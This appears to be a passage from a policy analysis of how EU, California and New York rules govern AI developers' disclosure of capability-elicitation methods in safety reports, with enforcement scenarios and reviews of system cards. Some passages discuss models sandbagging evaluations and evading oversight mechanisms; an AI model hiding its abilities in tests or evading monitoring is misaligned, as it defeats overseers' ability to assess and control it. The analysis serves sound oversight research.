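A precedent from medicine is more encouraging. In *PTC Therapeutics International v EMA* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release a clinical study report, because the manufacturer, which objected, hadn't shown specifically how disclosure would harm its commercial interests. Like a Model Report, a clinical study report is a company's evidence to a regulator about the safety of its own product. The comparison is weaker on security, since a drug trial rarely contains anything that would help an attacker. The agency had also already decided on the drug, while the AI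 Office may still be investigating a model's developer.

A request for a complete Model Report would probably fail, especially during an investigation. A request for a few test settings has a reasonable chance of succeeding, but it may be slow. The Commission has 15 working days to answer a request and another 15 to answer an appeal, and it can extend both periods. If the requester has to go to court, newer models will probably have replaced the one in question before the court rules.

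### What independent evaluators can publish

Outside evaluators can publish their findings without waiting for the company or the Commission. Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model after its release. That access includes the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the model's written reasoning.

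Signatories promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators meet certain conditions, such as not deliberately creating a significant risk to public safety. Evaluators must also follow the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. That procedure can't let the company delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because disclosure would materially increase the risk.

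The companies behind the position paper on the second draft argued that external assessors shouldn't be able to disclose results publicly, because this could discourage companies from cooperating. The drafters didn't accept this, but they lengthened the maximum delay from 30 days in the third draft to 30 business days, or about six weeks. If an evaluator tests a model for 20 business days from its release and the company uses the full delay, the public sees the results ten weeks after release.

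Evaluators who test a model before its release have less protection. The Code of Practice requires signatories to include any available reports from them in the Model Report, while letting the evaluators control the publication of their findings. But this applies only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and evaluators who need access to commercially confidential information must agree to protect it. The limit of 30 business days applies only to testing after release. An evaluator that signs a strict contract before release might therefore be unable to publish that the company tested the model badly, even though the AI Office could read the evaluator's report.

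Evaluators who test after release have more freedom to publish but may know less about the company's own tests. Measure 3.5 gives them access to the model but not to the company's elicitation records. If they can obtain the forty hacking exercises, they might get the model to solve 19 of them, or they might report a high score on a test of their own. Readers would learn that the model is more capable than the company's summary suggests, but not whether the company had made little effort or the evaluators had found a better method.

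## What must reports say about elicitation in California and New York?

When a large developer releases a frontier model, California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act require it to publish "summaries" of its risk assessments and their results. Neither law expressly requires the developer to describe how its testers elicited the model's capabilities. It has to disclose this only if a summary must include the assessment's method, and even then a sentence or two would probably be enough.

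In other ways, these laws give the public more than the EU does. They are compulsory, while the Code binds only the companies that sign it. They also require the developer to publish its transparency report by the time it releases the model, whereas the Code sets no deadline for a signatory's public summary.

### Who has to publish what

In both states, the threshold for a "frontier developer" is 10^26 training operations, and the threshold for a "large" one is $500 million in annual revenue. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the computing total, and affiliates' revenue toward the revenue total. The law applies as soon as a developer begins to train such a model. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites outside analysts' estimates that only a few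 models exceeded the computing threshold when the law passed.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the RAISE Act's original provisions with the current text. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

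Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with seven items: its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of these items concerns testing, so a start-up with billions in investment but little revenue could release a frontier model in either state without publishing any results from dangerous capability evaluations.

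Large developers must add "summaries of all of the following":

- "Assessments of catastrophic risks from the frontier model" that the developer conducted under its frontier AI framework
- "The results of those assessments"
- "The extent to which third-party evaluators were involved"
- "Other steps taken to fulfill the requirements of the frontier AI framework" for that model

This wording is from California's law, and New York's is almost the same. In both states, a developer can put this information in its system card instead of writing a separate report.

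The two laws use some elicitation terms, but never in the provisions on what a report must contain. "Fine-tuning" appears in the definition of a frontier model, where it counts towards the 10^26 operations. "Elicit" appears in the definition of a critical safety incident, which excludes deceptive behaviour that occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The laws address computing power only in training, not how much a model may use during a test. Neither law mentions scaffolding or the number of attempts.

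The item on third-party evaluators also requires little detail. A developer could write that an outside organisation tested the model for two weeks before release, without saying whether the testers had a helpful-only model, could fine-tune it, or had enough computing power for long runs.

The definition of "catastrophic risk" limits which tests a report must cover. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or evading control. The duty to publish therefore covers a test of whether a model can attack a network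 on its own, but a developer could arguably leave out a test of how much the model helps a human hacker.

### Does a summary include the method?

Neither law defines "summary". The invented developer gave its model one attempt at each of forty hacking exercises, with no tools. In its summary, the developer could report only that it assessed the risk of cyberattacks and that the model scored below the danger threshold. It could add that the model solved three of the forty exercises and that the threshold was twenty. It could also give the number of attempts, the tools and the token limit. Only this last version would show readers how weak the test was.

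The wording of the list is the best argument that a summary must include something about the method, because it requires the developer to summarise both the assessments and their results. If the results alone were enough, the item on assessments would add nothing, and courts generally avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant. The barest version of the invented report therefore looks inadequate, because it contains a result and almost nothing about the assessment.

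The purpose of SB 53 supports the same conclusion. The California Legislature found that some developers' reporting was not "consistent and sufficient", and that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary. It also instructed courts to construe the law liberally to achieve its purposes. New York's law contains a similar finding but no such instruction. Another bill analysis from the California Legislature states that a large developer's report "describes the risk assessments or risk mitigation assessments used by the developer", which is hard to do without giving some idea of how those assessments worked.

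In its September 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that the detail in developers' model cards varied widely, which could make some models falsely appear safer than others. Differences in elicitation can have the same effect if reports don't describe them.

The arguments that a summary can omit the number of attempts are also substantial. Summaries normally leave out that kind of detail. The July 2025 version of SB 53 required the results themselves, along with a published protocol describing testing procedures in "specific detail", but legislators later replaced both requirements. Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, wrote that they appreciated the reduced detail in the framework and the change to summaries. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told the committee that "safety disclosures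 have been streamlined and simplified", according to CalMatters' hearing transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). A court that looked at this history would probably hesitate to interpret "summary" as requiring the detail that legislators had removed.

Under SB 53, developers are also "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. A reporting standard such as STREAM is a good candidate for best practice, and under it, reports should describe the sampling strategy and the tools. A developer could argue that the California Legislature considered disclosures at that level and chose to make them optional. New York's law has no equivalent clause, so developers can't make this argument there, but the omission doesn't make best practice compulsory.

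The September analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". This probably means that SB 53 doesn't set a minimum quality for the testing or a template for the report. It can't mean that developers may leave out their methods, because the committee used almost the same sentence in July about a version that required developers to describe their testing procedures in specific detail. The September sentence also says that developers must explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks, and an explanation of how a developer assesses a risk would normally include some of its method.

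A summary probably has to identify the main tests and describe in general terms what they involved. The middle version of the invented report, with its forty exercises, three solutions and threshold of twenty, would therefore be acceptable. Readers of that version still couldn't tell whether the model lacked the ability or the testers made too little effort to draw it out.

The argument for requiring disclosure is stronger for a glaring weakness than for an ordinary setting. Running a hacking test without giving the model a command line changes what the test measures, so a summary that omits this arguably doesn't describe the assessment that took place. The argument applies less clearly to a limit of 20 million tokens, even though raising the limit to 80 million might take a model over the threshold.

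### What the framework can add

A large developer must also publish and comply with a frontier AI framework covering ten topics. The most relevant topic is "defining and assessing thresholds" that the developer uses to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. California requires a framework that "describes how" the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York requires one that "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" it. This difference matters for elicitation, although *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the two states' frameworks "identical".

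If a framework's only sentence on elicitation is "We use custom scaffolding and fine-tuning", that sentence might well satisfy California's wording because it describes an approach. It would be much harder to defend as a detailed description in New York.

A detailed description of how a developer uses a numerical threshold should state at least the number of attempts and how the developer scores them, though a developer might object that this topic covers only its thresholds and not elicitation. The threshold has little meaning without the test conditions, since changing the number of attempts alone can move a model across the threshold.

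Neither law specifies how much detail is enough. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices that California makes as it begins to implement SB 53. New York's regulator can write rules on such questions. Most large developers will probably publish one framework for both states, so Californians may benefit from New York's stricter wording after it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

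A precise framework could partly make up for a vague transparency report. For example, a framework might commit the developer to fine-tuning a helpful-only copy of every model and allowing at least 20 million tokens per attempt in hacking tests. Because the developer must comply with its framework, readers could assume it did both for each new model, even if the report on that model didn't mention them. The report's summary of "other steps taken" under the framework might also have to confirm this. Singer and Phillips-Robins read the reporting duty similarly, writing that large developers must explain how they complied with their frameworks.

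But developers write their own frameworks, so they have a reason to avoid precise commitments. A commitment such as "We elicit capabilities to a level appropriate to the threat" would let testers spend five weeks on one model and three days on the next. Even a detailed framework describes a general policy, so it can't show that a model refused a third of the questions, that a tool crashed in seven exercises, or that the score was still rising when testing stopped.

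A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days. Cutting the minimum from 20 million tokens to 2 million would surely be material. But the 30-day period might allow a developer to make the cut, release a model tested under the new policy, and publish the change a few weeks later. Until then, readers would assume the old minimum still applied.

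The framework must also explain how the developer decides that a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a new transparency report. This matters because better elicitation can reveal new abilities in a model that hasn't changed. A signatory of the EU Code would then have good reason to update its Model Report, but in California and New York the developer could say that it hadn't modified the model and so had nothing new to publish.

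### Redactions and omissions

Both laws let developers redact the documents they publish where "necessary" to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. Developers that do so must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

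As with the EU's public summaries, these grounds could justify redacting a dangerous prompt or a private scaffold, but hardly a token limit, the number of attempts or the hours of staff time. According to the advocacy group ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so an unnecessary redaction might easily go unchallenged.

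Readers can still learn something from a redaction. If a report states that the testers used a custom scaffold and that the developer has removed its description as a trade secret, readers learn that the scaffold exists and that they can't judge its quality. They can also ask why the developer needed to remove the description, and the full text still exists in case an investigator later asks for it.

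If the developer never mentions the scaffold, readers get no such signal. The developer has redacted nothing, so it doesn't have to describe or justify a gap, and the five-year rule doesn't apply. Neither law imposes a general duty to keep evaluation records, whereas signatories of the EU Code must keep detailed descriptions for at least ten years. A developer that wants to reveal as little as possible is therefore better off leaving elicitation out of its summary than including and redacting it, provided the omission doesn't make the report misleading.

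Whether the redaction rules apply to the method thus depends on what "summary" means. If a summary must include the method, a developer can withhold it only by redacting it for a permitted reason and marking the redaction. On a narrower reading, the developer can omit the method without giving a reason, which would give the business groups much of what they wanted. In their letter on SB 53, the groups objected to justifying redactions and argued that the law should not require confidential or proprietary information.

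### Confidential summaries on internal use

Large developers must also send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their frontier models. This includes models that a company uses itself but hasn't released. The EU's AI Office may never receive a Model Report about such models.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
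| Schedule | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule set by the developer | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the office accepts |
| Sharing with other agencies | No express power to share | At the office's discretion |
| Public records requests | Exempt | Exempt |

New York's office has more control over the schedule, but Davis Wright Tremaine advises large developers to consider whether to seek an agreement for less frequent summaries.

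The July version of SB 53 would have made these assessments public. Confidentiality should make it easier for a developer to include sensitive details, such as a working method for getting around safeguards, but neither law requires this. The required document is again a "summary", which leaves the same uncertainty about the elicitation method. Outside experts never see the summary, so they can't point out when it is uninformative.

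The duty also applies only to assessments the developer has carried out. The developer's framework must cover how it assesses risks from internal use, including "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms", but the developer chooses how often to assess those risks and how hard to test.

Sandbagging is a particular concern here because a model that can evade its monitoring might also hide that ability in a test. An official would want to know whether the testers fine-tuned the model or only prompted it, but a developer could report every three months that its model had failed to evade monitoring without saying which. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to demand the full assessment.

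## Can a state act against a report that hides weak elicitation?

California and New York can sue over a weakly tested model if the developer misled people about the testing or had promised to test more thoroughly. Their laws prohibit misleading statements about catastrophic risk and require large developers to follow their own frontier AI frameworks, but do not penalise weak elicitation in itself. A state will therefore struggle to act against a developer that said little about its testing and made few commitments.

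### Misleading statements and broken frameworks

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were "reasonable under the circumstances". The New York State Senate text has the same ban and exception.

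The ban covers misleading statements as well as false ones, so a true sentence can violate it. Silence probably can't, because the ban requires a statement. US securities law is similar. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence doesn't break the rule against misleading statements to investors, though a half-truth can. A California court wouldn't have to follow that case when interpreting SB 53, but it might find the distinction useful.

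The exception requires both good faith and reasonableness. Testers who sincerely trusted a careless test would meet only the good faith requirement. A developer whose model had sandbagged would have a much better defence if its testers had used good methods, because nobody yet has a reliable way to detect sandbagging.

The duty to follow a framework has no such exception. If a developer promised a test and didn't run it, good intentions are no defence, although they might reduce the penalty, which depends on the violation's severity. A broken framework promise is therefore the stronger basis for a lawsuit, as long as the promise is specific enough that a violation can be identified.

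### What four developers promise

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* contains the most definite promises. In tests where the model acts as an agent, Meta "will provide the model with a task-optimized agent scaffold" and review transcripts for failures that are easy to fix. Its first illustrative cut-off for hacking is a 75% success rate on simple exercises, with ten attempts at each. The invented developer's test, with one attempt and no tools, would clearly break the promise about scaffolding.

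Other parts of Meta's framework are looser. Agents get "a generous token budget, up to the maximum context length" (the amount of text a model can take in at once) or until performance levels off. If the context length were 1 million tokens, Meta could arguably stop every attempt there, although the UK AI Security Institute found hacking tasks that models solved only with limits above 10 million. Meta's elicitation "may include" fine-tuning, but the company promises to train the model in the dangerous subject only if it is considering releasing the weights or letting customers fine-tune the model.

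Meta also promises that its reports will include "details about elicitation, time and resources spent", which neither state's law expressly requires. If this document is Meta's framework under SB 53, as its contents suggest, California could enforce that promise. A Meta report that gave only a score and a threshold would then violate the law, even though the same report from a competitor might not.

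OpenAI promises much less in its official framework under SB 53, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026. The framework commits OpenAI to "state-of-the-art evaluations" and to treating any single round of elicitation "as a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling". It doesn't commit the company to fine-tuning, any particular scaffolding or a number of attempts. "State of the art" is as indefinite as in the EU Code, so California could probably act over a hacking test run without tools but not over a limit of 20 million tokens. The lower-bound promise concerns how OpenAI interprets its results, so only internal records would show a breach.

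OpenAI's more specific language is in its *Preparedness Framework*, a separate policy. Under the April 2025 version, testers use a copy of the model that almost never refuses, with the best scaffolding available, to approximate what an adversary could get out of the model. OpenAI says this policy covers practices that sometimes go beyond legal requirements.

Anthropic also separates its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it said shortly before the law took effect "will remain our voluntary safety policy". Anthropic's announcement describes a "tiered system for evaluating model capabilities" in the compliance framework. A commitment that general would be almost impossible to break through weak elicitation, so an enforceable promise would need more specific wording in the framework itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides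 for risk reports and outside review of them, which could expose weak testing. But skipping a step that appears only in the voluntary policy wouldn't violate the duty to follow the compliance framework.

A developer still can't lie about its voluntary policy. If it announced that it had followed the policy when it hadn't, that would probably be a false statement about its management of catastrophic risk.

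Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is "a set of protocols that aims to address severe risks". That aim is so general that a weak test would not breach it. A February 2025 version stated that the company would seek to give models appropriate scaffolding and other enhancements during elicitation, but failing to do so would not by itself show that the company had not tried. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, concludes that the current version still relies on internal judgement and has limited external accountability. Where a framework leaves the adequacy of testing to the company's judgement, a state would have to show that the company never made that judgement or made it dishonestly.

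### "Below threshold" after one attempt without tools

Suppose the invented developer publishes the sentence "The model scored below our danger threshold for cyberattacks." The model solved three of the forty exercises, and the threshold was twenty. The sentence omits that the model had one attempt at each exercise and no tools.

The state's best claim is that the sentence was misleading. It could also argue that a transparency report doesn't comply if its summary omits the method, but that argument depends on the disputed meaning of "summary". If the developer promised realistic tools in its framework, it broke that promise too.

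To prove the sentence misleading, the attorney general would first have to link it to catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The developer could dispute that link if its exercises measured how much the model helped human hackers. The attorney general would then have to show that readers took the sentence as evidence that the model lacked the ability, and that the missing details mattered.

The state's best evidence would be a better test of the released model. If the state's experts gave the model a command line and ten attempts at each exercise, and it solved thirty, the developer could hardly claim that the omission was immaterial. The model's refusals and filters wouldn't weaken this evidence, because they would usually lower the score. But if the model solved only five exercises, the omission would look much less important. The attorney general could still reasonably argue that readers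 deserve to know how well supported a safety claim is, even when the claim turns out to be correct, but a court might not accept that argument.

The developer would probably answer that it had always defined the threshold for single attempts, and that it believed the result. That belief might well be sincere, but it would be hard to call reasonable, because METR and the UK AI Security Institute have published a lot of evidence that such tests understate what models can do. An email from an engineer asking for a command line would make it harder still. The defence would be much stronger if the testers had used good scaffolding and a limit of 20 million tokens, since experts disagree about how much is enough. The exception therefore probably protects developers in most ordinary cases of under-elicitation, but not in the glaring ones.

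The state might hear about a report that hides weak elicitation from outsiders who get much higher scores after the model is released, but it would need the developer's records to show that the original test was weak.

### Strong elicitation that never happened

Suppose the report states that three engineers spent 600 hours on elicitation and fine-tuned a helpful-only copy of the model, when in fact two engineers spent three days on it and did no fine-tuning.

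A report that gives figures for elicitation work the developer didn't do makes a false statement about how the developer manages catastrophic risk. If the framework required that work, the developer also broke its framework, and any claim to have followed it would be false as well. The state must show that the work didn't take place, using timesheets, training logs or computing bills, and that the falsehood was material. It doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous. Materiality shouldn't be hard to show, since readers would use those figures to decide how far to trust the score.

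The developer's best defence would be that it made an honest mistake. Perhaps the report's author copied the figures from the test plan and a manager confirmed them. That could satisfy the good-faith half of the exception, but the court would still ask whether it was reasonable to publish the figures without checking the logs. The developer might also argue that the true score would have been the same, but it would have little evidence for that without the missing tests.

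The case would be much weaker if the report had claimed only "extensive elicitation". The developer could call three days extensive and describe the phrase as an opinion. Precise figures are more useful to readers but easier to prove false, so a cautious lawyer may advise the developer to publish the vague phrase instead.

Outsiders would almost never discover this lie by themselves, because testing the model doesn't reveal how many hours the company spent on elicitation. The state would need a tip from a company insider or an investigation already opened for another reason.

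### A promised test that the developer skipped

In the last case, the framework contains this sentence: "We will fine-tune a helpful-only copy of every frontier model before testing it for hacking." The developer is behind schedule, so it tests the ordinary model instead and describes that test accurately in its report.

A developer that commits in its framework to fine-tuning a model before testing it, and then does not, has broken the framework. The attorney general must show that the commitment covered this model and that the developer did not fine-tune it before the test, but need not prove that anyone was misled or that fine-tuning would have raised the score. If the developer also writes "we followed our framework" in the report, that statement is probably a separate violation.

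The developer's main defence would be the wording of its policy. A developer that wrote "we will fine-tune" would have little room to argue, but one that wrote "our elicitation may include fine-tuning" would have a complete defence. The developer might also claim that it had changed its policy before the test and was still within the 30 days allowed for publishing the change. The attorney general could then ask for dated records of the decision.

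This is the easiest of the three cases to discover if the report describes the test in detail. A reader could then compare that description with the framework and notice that the promised fine-tuning was missing.

A dispute about OpenAI shows how much depends on wording. In February 2026, the watchdog group the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The framework called for protection against behaviour such as deception and hiding abilities when a model reached the "high" risk level for cybersecurity, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach it.

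OpenAI denied the violation. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently over long periods. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

The dispute also involved a negative test result. OpenAI said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in its tests, which it described as stand-ins because it had no definitive way to measure that ability. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the ability was absent, since an earlier, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Whether the safeguards were necessary therefore depended partly on how strongly the negative result indicated that the model lacked the ability, which depends on elicitation. Nolan reported that the attorney general's office would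 neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI now has a separate framework for SB 53, so a similar complaint about a new model would have to rely on that document's wording or on the ban on misleading statements.

### Penalties and enforcement so far

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who can sue for a penalty | The attorney general only | The attorney general; the law gives private parties no right to sue |
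| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | None |

In both states, these penalties apply only to large developers. Both laws also forbid smaller frontier developers from misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but set no penalty for doing so. The state would have to use other laws, such as consumer protection law.

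The penalties are small for these companies. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum to count as a large developer, takes in about $1.4 million a day, so California's maximum penalty for one violation is less than a day's revenue. The developer could easily gain more than that by skipping five weeks of elicitation. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be €15 million.

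The penalty would be higher for several violations, but neither law sets a rule for counting them. If a developer skipped the promised fine-tuning for three models and each model counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million in California and $7 million in New York. An attorney general might try to count every skipped test as a separate violation.

SB 53 has no systematic checks, so ARI expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. It fears that enforcement will reach only fairly egregious cases. Whistleblower tips are probably the most important of these for hidden weak elicitation, because the people who ran the test know what they left out.

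SB 53 protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which should cover most people who run dangerous capability evaluations. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe the developer violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. An engineer who knows that a promised test never took place can therefore report it without showing that the model is dangerous.

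If an employee shows that reporting a concern contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Courts can also order temporary relief and award legal fees. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who uses it.

However, the provisions cover only employees, so someone at an outside testing firm would need protection from another law or a contract. They also don't cover an employee who goes to a journalist instead of the authorities. New York's law has no equivalent section, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that this sets it apart from most comparable frameworks. The state's general labour law protects some whistleblowers, but an engineer in New York would have to work out whether it applied.

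Once the state has a reason to investigate, it can demand records. In late September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The month before, he had opened a formal investigation into an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. A subpoena for elicitation logs could settle most of the factual questions in the three invented cases.

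California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The suit also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and calls the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance claims long predate SB 53, which leaves developers' duties under other laws intact.

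The suit shows that California is willing to challenge a developer's safety statements in court. But its central complaint, as the attorney general describes it, is that the tests were dangerous. The invented cases concern tests that were too weak, which is almost the opposite problem. No known enforcement action in either state has yet depended on elicitation effort.

### The incentive to promise less

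A developer can break only a definite promise, so these rules give developers a reason to word their commitments cautiously. ARI points out that SB 53 doesn't stop a company from stating that it does essentially nothing about these risks, or from dropping a commitment by publishing an updated policy. New York's requirement for detail should discourage the emptiest wording, but it doesn't set a minimum level of testing.

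Anthropic and OpenAI have legitimate reasons to separate their legal commitments from their broader safety policies, since the laws define the relevant risks differently than the companies do, and the companies can try out new ideas in a voluntary policy. But the separation also lets a company publish an ambitious promise about elicitation without including it in the framework that a state can enforce.

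But public comparison discourages companies from promising too little, because outsiders read the published frameworks closely. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers, so a company that promises less than its competitors can expect someone to notice. When Anthropic substantially rewrote its voluntary policy in February 2026, GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* analysed the changes. SB 53 also requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, and Anthropic supported the law partly because under it commitments "can't be abandoned quietly".

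Meta's framework is some evidence for this view, because Meta promised to disclose its elicitation effort when no state required it. But critics can compare only what companies publish, such as whether a framework promises a task-optimised scaffold. They can't tell whether a company with an impressive framework spent five weeks on elicitation or three days, and a company that expects no one to find out has little reason to worry about its critics or a $1 million penalty.

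## What do published reports say about elicitation?

Reed and colleagues compared the spring 2025 safety reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM. They found that none of the reports fully described the elicitation for any chemical or biological test. The comparison is a useful baseline because the last of the reports came out on June 27, 2025, before the EU's Code was final and before California passed SB 53. By September 2026, Anthropic was publishing token limits and numbers of attempts for some biology tests, but not the hours its staff had spent on elicitation.

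### The baseline from spring 2025

Two of the three researchers independently graded most of the tests, noting the evidence for each judgement, and then all three met to resolve disagreements. They sent the grades to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finishing. Only one researcher did the first pass on the Gemini report.

The grades varied a lot, even within one report. OpenAI's write-up of ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, while its write-up of long-form questions on biological risk met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best write-up met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's best met 5 of 19.

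The companies could have improved a lot by copying each other. On SecureBio's virology test, for example, only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, and only the other two gave human experts' scores. Across the three reports, 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by at least one write-up, and eight were fully met by at least one. No write-up met the other seven, which include the criterion on elicitation methods, according to Reed and colleagues. This seems to mean no test reached even the half-point minimum on that criterion.

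The reports contained some basic information on elicitation, and OpenAI warned in its report that evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do.

Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have left out details because they could help attackers, because they had commercial value, or because nobody thought to include them. The last explanation is plausible for these reports, since STREAM didn't exist when the companies wrote them. The other two hardly explain leaving out something as basic as whether there was a scaffold.

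The sample was small, and it probably makes reporting look better than it is, because Reed and colleagues chose companies that already published a lot about these tests. All three researchers also helped to write STREAM, and they accept that other graders could reasonably disagree with some of their judgements. Their overall impression is that reports have become more detailed over time.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent but much coarser. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. Elicitation for dangerous capability evaluations is one of six indicators in the risk assessment domain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ in that domain, Meta got a D+ and xAI got a D-. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts graded whole domains and chose their own weights for the indicators, so these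 grades don't show how well a company elicits its models.

The index does credit Anthropic with "strong elicitation" in its tests of autonomous research and scheming. That praise is for the testing, not for how Anthropic describes it, and Reed and colleagues graded different tests.

### Four tests from 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, covers one model in two configurations. Fable has strict safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. The biology section includes multiple-choice virology questions with images. It also includes an RNA design task, in which the model studies measurements of some RNA sequences, predicts the scores of others and designs new ones.

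CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a useful comparison because it comes from an outside evaluator, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI tested the Chinese model, which has published weights, on two sets of hacking tasks. CTF-Archive draws on 285 difficult hacking exercises. In ExploitBench, the model starts from a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine and has to build the most powerful attack it can.

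The table shows what each write-up discloses, with page numbers from the two documents. "Absent" means that the write-up of that test doesn't mention the item, though the testers may still have addressed it. For the virology questions, Anthropic also refers readers to its earlier system cards.

| | Virology questions | RNA design | CTF-Archive | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Partly (p. 17) | Stated (p. 17) | Stated (p. 19) | Stated (p. 19) |
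| Prompting | Absent | Partly (p. 25) | Partly (p. 19) | Partly (p. 19) |
| Scaffolding | Absent | Absent | Stated (p. 19) | Stated (p. 20) |
| Tools | Absent | Stated (p. 25) | Absent | Absent |
| Fine-tuning | Partly (p. 17) | Absent | Partly (p. 19) | Partly (p. 19) |
| Attempts | Partly (p. 24) | Stated (p. 25) | Absent | Absent |
| Token limit | Absent | Stated (p. 25) | Stated (p. 19) | Partly (p. 20) |
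| Staff time | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

For fine-tuning, "partly" means the testers disclosed whether they used a copy of the model without refusals, but not whether they trained it to do better on the test. For ExploitBench, CAISI gave a limit of 300 messages instead of a token limit.

The RNA task has the most detailed entry. Each model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor, standard scientific software and 1 million tokens, and Anthropic ran eight attempts. A strict grader using STREAM might still give the entry no credit for elicitation methods because it omits whether the testers used scaffolding or fine-tuning, which one more sentence could cover. The entry is more useful than such a grade suggests because it includes token and time limits.

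Readers can also see how the scoring rule affects the result. Anthropic compared the model with 57 people who did the same task, and asked whether its average beat the 75th percentile and whether it beat the best person. On prediction, the average passed the 90th percentile, and one of the eight attempts beat the best person. A reader who thinks the maximum matters more than the average can draw a different conclusion from the same runs. Someone using the model would need further measurements to check the predictions against before they could identify the best attempt.

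Anthropic repeated the RNA task and gave the model more help: eight graded reports on an older model's attempts, 24 hours of tool use and 2 million tokens. The model improved on every measure, so the original score wasn't its limit. But Anthropic added the reports and the larger budget at the same time, so readers can't tell which of them made the difference.

A third biology test, on whether modified virus shells will assemble correctly, separates these effects better. Anthropic kept the limits at 24 hours and 2 million tokens and varied the model's resources. In one condition the model had only its own reasoning, in another it had a specialised protein model, and in others it had data to train its own. It made eight attempts in each condition. Anthropic also told the model to keep working until it was confident it couldn't improve, which should mean fewer runs end with most of the budget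 unused.

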